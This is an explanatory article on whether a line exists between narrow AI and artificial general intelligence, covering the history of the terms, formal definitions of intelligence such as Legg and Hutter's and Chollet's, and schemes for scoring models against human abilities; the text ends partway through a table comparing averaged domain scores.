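# Narrow AI and Artificial General Intelligence: Where the Boundary Lies and Whether Gradual Progress Crosses It

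## What do "narrow AI" and "AGI" mean?

Narrow AI, also called specialised AI, is AI built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most or all cognitive tasks, roughly those people can do without using their bodies. A common position is that the world should have better narrow AI and no AGI. That position makes sense only if there is a boundary between the two, and it works in practice only if narrow systems can keep improving without crossing it.

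### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. He used the term for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He was concerned that a state with such systems would no longer depend on people to run mines, fly aircraft or plan battles.

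The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought was too controversial. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and that Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

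"Narrow AI" was the term used in contrast to AGI. Goertzel (2007) believed he had got it from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and his usual example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel applied the label to most AI research of their day, which produced programs that were each good in one area, such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or algebra.

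The terms began partly as a complaint. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, traces the popularity of "AGI" to researchers who felt that their field had settled for single tasks and lost sight of its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it sorted colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everybody else. She also points out that many of the narrow projects later advanced the field, though Goertzel thought they had helped very little.

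A third term, "strong AI", often turns up as a synonym for AGI and means something different. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. To attack that claim he imagined himself locked in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside take him for a native speaker, although he understands no Chinese at all. How many tasks a program can do plays no part in the argument. Searle's main target was in fact a very limited program, built by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories such as a man's visit to a restaurant. Gubrud, for his part, wrote that his far more capable systems did not have to be "conscious". A narrow system could have a mind and a general one could lack it, for anything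 the definitions rule out. The terms still get mixed up: the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists "Weak AI", originally the opposite of Searle's term, beside narrow AI in a table in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*

### General-purpose AI, AGI and superintelligence

Most of the AI that people now use fits neither definition in the opening paragraph. A chatbot can handle many kinds of task, so it is not a one-task system, but it can do this without matching capable humans at most of them. Such a system is usually called general-purpose AI, which means AI that handles many kinds of task, including ones outside its specific training, at any level of skill. AGI requires a standard of skill as well as this breadth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by experts whom 30 countries helped to nominate, warns against confusing the two and adds that several existing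 systems already meet its criteria for general-purpose AI.

People disagree about how high that standard is. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard he notes no human meets. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

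Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI and far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*.

Some researchers doubt that these terms refer to anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, and some of those abilities work against each other. Young children learn fast and plan badly, and she thinks the two are connected. Goertzel grants much of this. He writes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, but that some systems can be more general than others. That comparison is enough to make "narrow" and "general" useful terms,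 though it doesn't show that there is a boundary between them.

### Generality, performance and autonomy

Much of the confusion about particular systems comes from conflating three properties. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) separate two of them in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They define performance as how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a chosen level of performance. They compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose would be compared with that of fluent, literate people.

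Autonomy is the degree to which a system pursues a goal without human direction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades it on a six-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. A system at the lowest level can act only as its user dictates, while one at the highest does everything without oversight. An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

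Four systems show that a system can have one of these properties without another. The performance ratings for the two specialised systems and the chatbot come from Morris and colleagues.

| System | Generality | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go program | One game | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Chooses every move itself, within a game that people set up |
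| AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor | One scientific problem and its near relatives | Better than any human | Very low: returns a prediction for whatever a researcher submits |
| ChatGPT as of 2023, a chatbot | Wide | About that of an unskilled person on most tasks, and of a typical skilled adult on a few, such as short essays | Low: answers a message, then waits |
| Claude Code, a software agent | Wide | Strong at programming, uneven elsewhere | High: plans and carries out many steps towards a goal |

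The chatbot's rating is long out of date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading general-purpose systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists, but still fail at some basic tasks. People call this unevenness a jagged profile.

A chatbot and an agent may also run on the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that one model's profile can vary greatly with the tools and environment its developers give it. A company can therefore greatly increase a system's autonomy without training the model further.

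AlphaFold is hard to classify. Morris and colleagues and Aguirre call it narrow AI, but the 2026 safety report lists a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to several jobs, including predicting how proteins interact and designing small ring-shaped proteins. The classifications differ partly because AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecule, and partly because the answer depends on whether "predicting molecular structure" counts as one task or several. This report treats AlphaFold 3 as narrow because it performs a small family of tasks and cannot do unrelated ones such as drafting a letter, though the definition doesn't specify how small that family must be.

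*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for treating generality as either "narrow" or "general", and propose five levels instead. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls a system narrow if it depends on human intervention to adapt when its circumstances change, regardless of how many tasks it can do. Most of the large models behind today's chatbots are narrow by that test, so whether a system counts as narrow depends on the author's definition.

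### Two ways for AI to get better

"Better AI" can mean more skill at one task or the ability to do more tasks. Morris and colleagues rate the chess program Deep Blue at or above the 99th percentile of skilled players, and Stockfish, a modern one, above every human alive. Decades of improvement separate the two, but both are narrow AI. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* notes that AlphaGo, despite its strength at Go, cannot play chess "even on a basic level". Only adding tasks obviously leads from a narrow system towards AGI. More skill at a single task might also lead there indirectly, for instance if the methods behind it turn out to work on other tasks, but we would have to discover that, because it does not follow from the definitions.

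A chatbot already has much of the breadth that AGI requires, so it differs from AGI largely in performance, and every across-the-board improvement closes some of the gap. The definitions plainly allow for better protein prediction without AGI, but it is harder to argue that they allow for much better chatbots without it.

Chatbots are broad because of how developers make them. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Further rounds of training turn this text predictor into a useful assistant. Developers don't have to pick the tasks in advance, because the original training text contains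 tax advice, chess commentary and computer code, and getting better at predicting it brings some ability at each.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would need about three years for that. Compute is easy to count, but it measures what went into a model rather than what it can do. Recent gains have come increasingly from later rounds of training and from extra computation while the model is in use.

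To find out what a system can do, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. But scores can mislead. Mitchell points out that a machine that does well on a bar exam may not be able to do what a person with a similar score could, and the 2026 safety report finds that pre-release tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

### Three questions that sound like one

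"Is there a line between narrow AI and AGI?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the two differ in kind, or whether AGI is only more of what narrow systems already have. The second is whether development will pass from one to the other gradually or in a jump. The third, a practical question, is whether anyone can state the line precisely enough for a company, a court or an inspector to act on it.

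Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, as growing up shows. Adults differ from children in ways that matter, and the change is gradual, yet the law in many countries draws an exact line by letting people vote from their eighteenth birthday. If a country let elders judge each young person's maturity instead, it would have no exact line, but children would grow up just as before. Sudden change doesn't always make someone an adult either, since a teenager can grow several centimetres in a summer and still not be one.

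Arguments about AI often confuse the three. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". That is a claim about the path to AGI, and it leaves open whether AGI differs in kind from earlier AI. Aguirre holds both that his categories are points on continuous spectra and that some of them mark crucial thresholds in AI's effects on society, a combination that looks impossible when the three are confused. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". He is probably right, given how far the definitions diverge. But a legislature needs only one definition it can apply, just as it can set a voting age without satisfying every theory of maturity.

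## Is there a property that makes an intelligence general?

If AGI differs in kind from narrow AI, general systems must have some property that narrow ones lack, however skilled the narrow ones become. The best-known attempts to define general intelligence mathematically don't identify such a property. They give a scale with no point where an intelligence becomes general. A bolder proposal would draw a sharp line by comparing general intelligence to a computer's ability to run any program. Other theorists argue that nothing could be general in the required sense, because any method that does well on some problems must do badly on others.

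### Scoring an agent in every environment at once

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" a few years earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to a person, a fly and a chess program. They condensed dozens of existing definitions into one idea, that intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses this idea as a formula.

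In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward when it is right. An agent that always guesses "one" wins half the time, and no strategy does better. An environment can also be chess, or anything else a computer could in principle simulate. They cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so an agent's score, which is its expected total reward, falls between 0 and 1.

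There are infinitely many environments, which rules out a plain average. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight. They measure the complexity of an environment, K, by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a few lines of code can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Every extra bit of K halves an environment's weight. The intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its scores over all environments μ:

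Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ.

The preference for simplicity is Occam's razor. If a test shows 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number, nearly everyone answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should reward agents for preferring the simpler rule, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

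A toy case shows how the formula scores specialists. Suppose only three environments exist, A, B and C, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist scores perfectly in A and zero in B and C, while a generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

| Agent | Score in A | Score in B | Score in C | Total, weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total, weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
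|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

With the first set of weights, the generalist's total is only slightly higher than the specialist's. If the generalist scored 0.55 everywhere, its total would be about 0.48, and the specialist would count as more intelligent. Breadth raises the total only through the extra reward it brings, and enough skill in one heavily weighted environment can outweigh it. The scale also has no step at which a system becomes general. If the specialist gradually learned B, its total would rise smoothly from 0.5 to 0.75.

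The formula captures part of what people mean by "narrow". Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low, because chess has a small weight and the machine gets little reward anywhere else. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. No computer can run AIXI, or even calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general.

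They were less sure where people belong on the scale. Much of the human brain processes information from human senses, and they thought some machine-learning algorithms might score as well as people or better. A scale that may rank people below a learning algorithm is a poor guide to where AGI begins, since the usual definitions of AGI refer to people.

In the last column of the table, the agents and environments are the same, but A now weighs 1/8 and the specialist's score drops to 0.125. Changing the programming language is enough to cause this, because the length of the shortest program depends on the language. A language with a built-in command for C and none for A could make C the 1-bit environment and A the 3-bit one. Mathematicians can often ignore this dependence because a program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so the shortest programs in the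 two languages differ in length by at most the length of the translator. In this formula, though, the length is an exponent, so two extra bits divide a weight by four.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of language can distort an intelligence score. In its example, one environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there sends it either to "heaven", with maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. Any agent that happens to choose correctly scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001. This scale has a sharp division, but it reflects only whether the agent's first action was lucky.

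They also prove that for any program, even one that does nothing, some language puts it as near the top of the scale as anyone likes. Another language can put AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, near the bottom. These languages give most of the weight to an environment that punishes every departure from some arbitrary rule of behaviour. The change to the language can be small. Making AIXI follow such a rule for as long as the rule promises a reward above 0.001 lengthens ordinary programs by only about ten bits.

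Leike and Hutter themselves call these languages unnatural. The obvious fix is to allow only natural ones, but when they wrote, nobody had found a principled way to do that. The physicist Markus Müller had tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another option is to require short translators to and from a standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple languages to make little difference for highly capable agents, which is plausible, but they give no proof. The formula does compare agents precisely once people agree on a language, but it doesn't determine which language they should choose, and it includes no threshold for general intelligence.

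### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its results, however it gets them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds perfect conversations by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and most people feel such a machine wouldn't be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that if the machine succeeds across a wide range of environments, its use of a table is no reason to deny that it's intelligent.

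François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through hand-coded knowledge or training data.

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can learn much else. For people, skill is therefore good evidence of general ability. In the 1970s, many researchers assumed that the same would hold for machines, and that a champion-level program would need planning, abstraction and several kinds of learning. Deep Blue reached that level by searching through possible moves, and building it taught researchers very little about human thought.

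Chollet sees the same pattern in OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. After 45,000 years' worth of practice, it beat top players in a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. He compares such systems to a table that answers each new situation with the stored response to the most similar old one. Given enough stored situations, the table could master any video game without getting better at anything else.

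Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A system's intelligence depends on the range of tasks considered, how much they differ from anything it has met, and how little built-in knowledge and experience it needs to master them. Suppose two programs reach the same level at an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand. If they started with equal knowledge, the first is more intelligent, though they would score the same on a test of skill. But if a programmer had studied the puzzle beforehand and written the solution into the first program, its result would be evidence only of the programmer's intelligence. For this reason, Chollet wants tests whose tasks are new to the developers as well as to the system, and he built the ARC benchmark of visual pattern puzzles on that principle.

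Chollet uses this definition to rank systems by how broadly they generalise. A noughts-and-crosses program with a stored answer for every position ranks lowest, because it never has to handle a new position. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs ranks above it, and a robot that could make coffee in any unfamiliar kitchen would rank higher still. The highest level is for systems that can handle entirely new kinds of task. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other intelligent species, had reached it. He placed the neural networks of the time near the bottom, but he did not claim to have proved that they must stay there, and he allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly.

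Chollet's theory comes closer to a principled line than a weighted sum of scores does. A system that can do only what its makers prepared it for differs from one that can handle what nobody foresaw, and more practice at chess doesn't turn the first into the second. But Chollet denies that general intelligence is something a system "either possesses or lacks". Efficiency and novelty both come in degrees, and his theory sets no maximum number of examples that a general intelligence may need.

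Others doubt that his definition captures intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the approach may in practice measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

Chollet's definition also doesn't match the concern that leads people to call for narrow AI and no AGI. If a company spent huge sums training a system on billions of examples until it could do every office job as well as the people who now do them, the system might be hardly intelligent by his definition. The office workers would still lose their jobs, and governments would face most of the problems they associate with AGI. The system's inefficient learning would start to matter when the jobs changed and it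 needed another billion examples to keep up. Learning efficiency is therefore important for predicting how a system will cope with a changing world, but a system could match people at today's tasks without it if training for each skill separately proved affordable.

### The comparison with Turing-completeness

A sharp line between narrow and general intelligence requires a property that a system either has or lacks. Turing-completeness is an example from computer science. A set of rules is Turing-complete if it can express any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. A basic pocket calculator can add and multiply, but it can't sort a list or play chess. If it also had enough memory to write in and a way to repeat a step until some condition holds, it could compute anything a supercomputer can, only far more slowly. Adding more rules after that would not expand what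 it can compute.

Some people who expect AGI to arrive abruptly think a general mind can invent a new way of thinking for any problem it meets, build further ideas on top of it, and so give itself whatever ability it lacks. They think other minds rely on a stock of tricks from evolution, training or a programmer, and that adding tricks never makes those minds general. On this account, practically all humans have the general faculty, but they aren't superintelligent because their brains have limited computing power and they can't freely rewrite their own instincts.

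The main evidence for such a property is that people seem able to understand anything they study. They can generally work out what an animal is doing and why, and scientists haven't found a process that they are certain no human could model. If every mind were a collection of special-purpose tricks, some animals should have tricks that humans lack, and zoologists should find octopuses, say, reaching their goals by steps that no human could understand.

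That evidence is weaker than it looks. If some regularity in nature were beyond human understanding, scientists would probably record it as noise, so we can't infer much from their failure to notice one. Understanding octopuses shows that people are cleverer than octopuses, but it doesn't show that people have reached a ceiling on intelligence.

Critics of the analogy also ask how anyone could tell which side of the line a system is on. A language model that reasons in writing can propose a strategy, evaluate it, keep it if it works and give parts of the task to copies of itself. That looks like a weak form of the general faculty, but early models that could do it did not go on to acquire every other ability.

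Defenders have suggested inventing a board game about as complex as chess, explaining it in words, and seeing whether the model plays as well as an average person who is also new to it. But if the model did well, someone would have to show that the game was different enough from all existing ones, and nobody knows how to measure that. Defenders have also suggested training a model only on knowledge from before a certain date and asking it for later discoveries. If the gap is only a year or two, the model may succeed by combining two known ideas that no single scientist had happened to learn. Nearly all humans would fail too if the gap were eighty years, yet the theory is supposed to count them as general.

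Some defenders of the idea that such a property exists conclude that behaviour can't show whether a model has it, and that researchers will have to look inside the networks for the mechanism. They may be right, but they haven't yet formally described the mechanism. Until they do, almost anything a model achieves is compatible with its being narrow.

A more damaging objection accepts that there is a threshold. Universality may be all-or-nothing even though the quantities that produce it, such as the complexity and breadth of what a network has learned, grow steadily. A system just past the threshold would then be hardly more capable than one just short of it, just as making a calculator with a tiny memory Turing-complete hardly makes it more useful. Defenders of the threshold's importance answer that a system needs outside correction to improve until it crosses the threshold, after which it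 can build on its own ideas. They point out that AI has already predicted protein structures better than any hand-designed method, which suggests that existing data contain much that nobody has yet worked out. Critics reply that self-reinforcing progress is not new, since AI already helps researchers build better AI, and that nobody has shown why one more loop of this kind should be so much stronger.

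The analogy is also weak because Turing-completeness is common. Any laptop has it, as far as its memory allows, and so does a person following instructions with a pencil and enough paper. A laptop running a chess program is as universal a computer as one running a chatbot, so being able to compute anything in principle can't be what separates general intelligence from narrow. The difference has to lie in what a system can work out for itself in a reasonable time and with limited memory, and both time and memory come in degrees. The analogy does show that small additions can in principle produce a difference in kind, but it gives no reason to think that this happens with intelligence.

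### The argument that no intelligence is general

Alison Gopnik's view that there is no such thing as general intelligence has a mathematical counterpart in the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem is weighted equally.

For example, suppose a sequence of noughts and ones starts 1, 1, 1 and the task is to guess the fourth digit. Only two sequences fit, 1111 and 1110. If they are equally likely, a rule that predicts more of the same and a rule that predicts a change are each right half the time. The same holds whatever the first three digits are, so every fixed rule for guessing the last digit from the others is right for exactly eight of the sixteen possible sequences.

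The objection depends on giving every sequence equal weight. If 1111 is nine times as likely as 1110, the first rule is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. Legg and Hutter dismiss the objection to their own measure on these grounds, because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Chollet similarly argues that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, and that the problems that come up in it are nothing like a uniform sample of all conceivable problems. If every sequence were equally likely, the past would be no guide to the future, so no person or machine could learn anything from experience.

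The theorems therefore rule out a method that is better than its rivals on average over all conceivable problems, but they leave open whether one system could be better at every problem people actually face. Such a system would rely on the structure of the world, and building in more assumptions about that structure can improve its performance in environments that fit them while worsening it in others. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with driving. AIXI, the theoretically ideal generalist, would drive worse than the software in Google's self-driving cars because it starts with no knowledge of Earth, but it would outperform that software in environments that have nothing to do with roads.

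Majumdar (2026) builds a formal theory on this dependence in *The Relativity of AGI*. He treats "this system is AGI" as an incomplete statement, like "this town is nearer". To complete it, a speaker has to specify a family of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The system must then meet nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires it to reach a set standard with at least a set probability on a task drawn at random. Others include learning within a task, transferring what it learned to new tasks, and coping with small disturbances.

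Majumdar's main result is that the same system can be AGI under one mix of tasks and not under another. This follows because a system that does well at one task and badly at another passes if the mix contains only the first and fails if it contains only the second. Majumdar also shows that anyone who demands a good average under every possible mix is judging the system by its worst task, since one possible mix contains only that task. Both results are correct but unsurprising. They imply that a claim about AGI must specify which tasks it covers.

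Majumdar also argues that AGI status is fragile, writing in the abstract that "arbitrarily small perturbations" of the task mix can destroy it. He proves a weaker claim, because small shifts can disqualify only systems that were already marginal. Suppose breadth requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system fails on 4%. If 2% of the weight moves onto tasks that it can't do, its failure rate rises to about 5.9% and it no longer qualifies. A system that fails on 1% would fail on about 3% after the same shift and still qualify. A further theorem, against universal robustness, has a gap in its proof. Majumdar shows that some disturbances will make a system do worse on some tasks, but his definition of robustness permits a certain share of such cases, so the conclusion follows only if that share is zero.

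His last major result is that no program can decide correctly, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. He derives it from Rice's theorem, a 1953 proof that there can be no universal checker for what programs do. The same limit applies to all other software, and engineers deal with it by testing each particular program. If the tasks are finite in number and each has a time limit, an evaluator can in principle find out whether a system is AGI by running it on all of them.

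Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify the tasks and how to score them. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that there is no line between narrow and general AI. Speed is relative too, and police can still enforce a speed limit because everyone measures speed against the road. Majumdar allows for a similar convention when he says that a claim can be coherent if it is limited to a structured set of task mixes. People who define AGI by what humans can do already limit the tasks this way, though they seldom say how much weight each task gets.

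### How general people are

Chollet argues that human intelligence isn't general in any deep sense, which makes it harder to defend using people as the reference point. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to call someone generally fit. Yet even the fittest person would quickly die on the surface of Venus or in interstellar space, where conditions are far more typical of the universe than those on Earth.

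He thinks the mind is similar, and gives examples. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, perhaps because their ancestors had to navigate. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a very simple algorithm that always goes next to the farthest point. They can solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and are effectively helpless in four. Few can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads.

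The opposite case starts from the same facts. Evolution shaped human bodies and brains for a small set of environments, yet people with those brains learned to play the piano and do linear algebra. Chollet calls this "remarkable", and he reserves the word "generality" for competence across the range of human experience. He uses "universality" for competence at every task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe, and he doesn't consider it a reasonable goal for AI. This distinction resolves much of the dispute over whether people are general, because people can learn an unusually wide range of tasks that evolution never prepared them for but are hopeless at a far wider range that they hardly ever have reason to think about.

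The human range is a parochial choice, but a sensible one for anyone deciding what AI to build. Worrying consequences, such as people losing their jobs or losing control of institutions, depend on which human tasks machines can take over and little on skill at four-dimensional packing puzzles. Choosing this range still leaves open how much of it a system must cover and how well. Chollet expects that engineers could gradually widen what their systems can do until it covers the human range, and improve them within that range until they match or surpass people. A system just above human ability would then differ very little from one just below it.

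## How is generality measured, and have today's models reached AGI?

Anyone who measures generality against human abilities still has to choose the tasks, set the standard and decide how to combine the results. Researchers have made these choices differently, so the same models count as AGI under some schemes and fall well short of it under others. Most of the argument in 2026 over whether AGI has arrived stems from these differences.

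### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues sort systems into a grid with six levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | Crowd workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
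| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this cell is superintelligence) |

A general system qualifies for a performance level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. It doesn't need a body, but it must be able to learn new skills and request help when it needs it. Its level doesn't depend on how it works inside or whether anyone has put it to use.

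Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 in the general column of their grid, at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". Later papers sometimes misreport this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), for example, says they rated the systems of the day as "Competent" narrow AI and denied them any level of AGI. The grid does list language models in the Competent Narrow cell, but only for a few tasks such as short essays and simple programs. A system can count as general on this grid while still being poor at most tasks.

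"Emerging AGI" is therefore a much weaker label than it sounds. Morris and colleagues think that most earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg's, correspond to Level 2, and that OpenAI's charter corresponds to Level 4. They also reject the 2023 claim by AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that the leading chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss and attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues think a model that writes code on any subject but often gets it wrong is broad but doesn't perform well enough.

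Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would replace the narrow and general columns with five degrees of generality, which they treat as one of four graded properties of an agent, alongside autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of its goals. The middle degrees help to classify an agent that can write, test and repair any kind of software but can do nothing else. The narrow column is for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", so it would group this agent with a program that only plays Go. With five degrees, an evaluator can rank the agent between the Go program and a chatbot. However, the five degrees replace one boundary with four and don't settle where "general" begins.

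Placing a late-2026 model on the grid requires a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues deliberately didn't supply. They also left open what share of the tasks a system must pass. In one place they accept a majority, and in another they expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100%. If a model matched the median skilled adult on 700 of 1,000 tasks, it would be Competent AGI under the majority rule but only Emerging AGI if the bar were 90%. They add that a tester can show a system is *not* AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The model in this example would probably fail many such tasks.

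Level 2 is also harder to reach than the word "competent" suggests. Only people with the relevant skill count, so the bar is the median lawyer for contract law and the median chemist for organic chemistry. Hardly anyone reaches the median in more than a few such fields, but a Competent AGI would match average professionals at their own tasks across a wide range of them.

### Ten domains and one score

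*A Definition of AGI* instead compares AI with a single well-educated adult. Its 33 authors, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of mental testing, using statistics to find which results were correlated. It divides cognition into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper's framework uses ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and a system is AGI when it scores 100.

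| Domain | Something a tester might check | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a list of digits after several operations | 2 | 4 |
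| Long-term memory storage | Remembering the gist of a film seen earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keeping to a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into smaller parts; general knowledge, for instance, gives two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a model by hand with new examples. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also makes the scores depend more on the tester's judgment.

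The 30-point increase in the total came entirely from seven of the ten domains. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. If they stayed the same and every other domain reached full marks, the total would stop at 77. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 before the end of the decade, but the separate scores give less support to that forecast.

These scores are for a model from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But the scale can't measure part of that improvement. Its standard is what an educated adult knows, so GPT-5 already got all ten points in mathematics, and a later model that solves problems no mathematician could solve would get the same score. The framework also isn't meant to predict which jobs AI will take over, since it leaves out specialised professional knowledge.

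### Why the averaging rule matters

Adding up scores from ten equally weighted domains amounts to averaging them, and very different systems can have the same average. Profile A below scores 57% in every domain. Profile B has perfect scores in half the domains and very low scores in the rest. The last row gives GPT-5's results from the previous table as percentages, from highest to lowest.

| Profile | Scores in the ten domains (%) | Average | Lowest | Domains at 50% or more |
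|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 in all ten | 57 | 57 | 10 |
| B | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 20, 20, 20, 10, 0 | 57 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 100, 100, 90, 70, 60, 40, 40, 40, 30, 0 | 57 | 0 | 5 |

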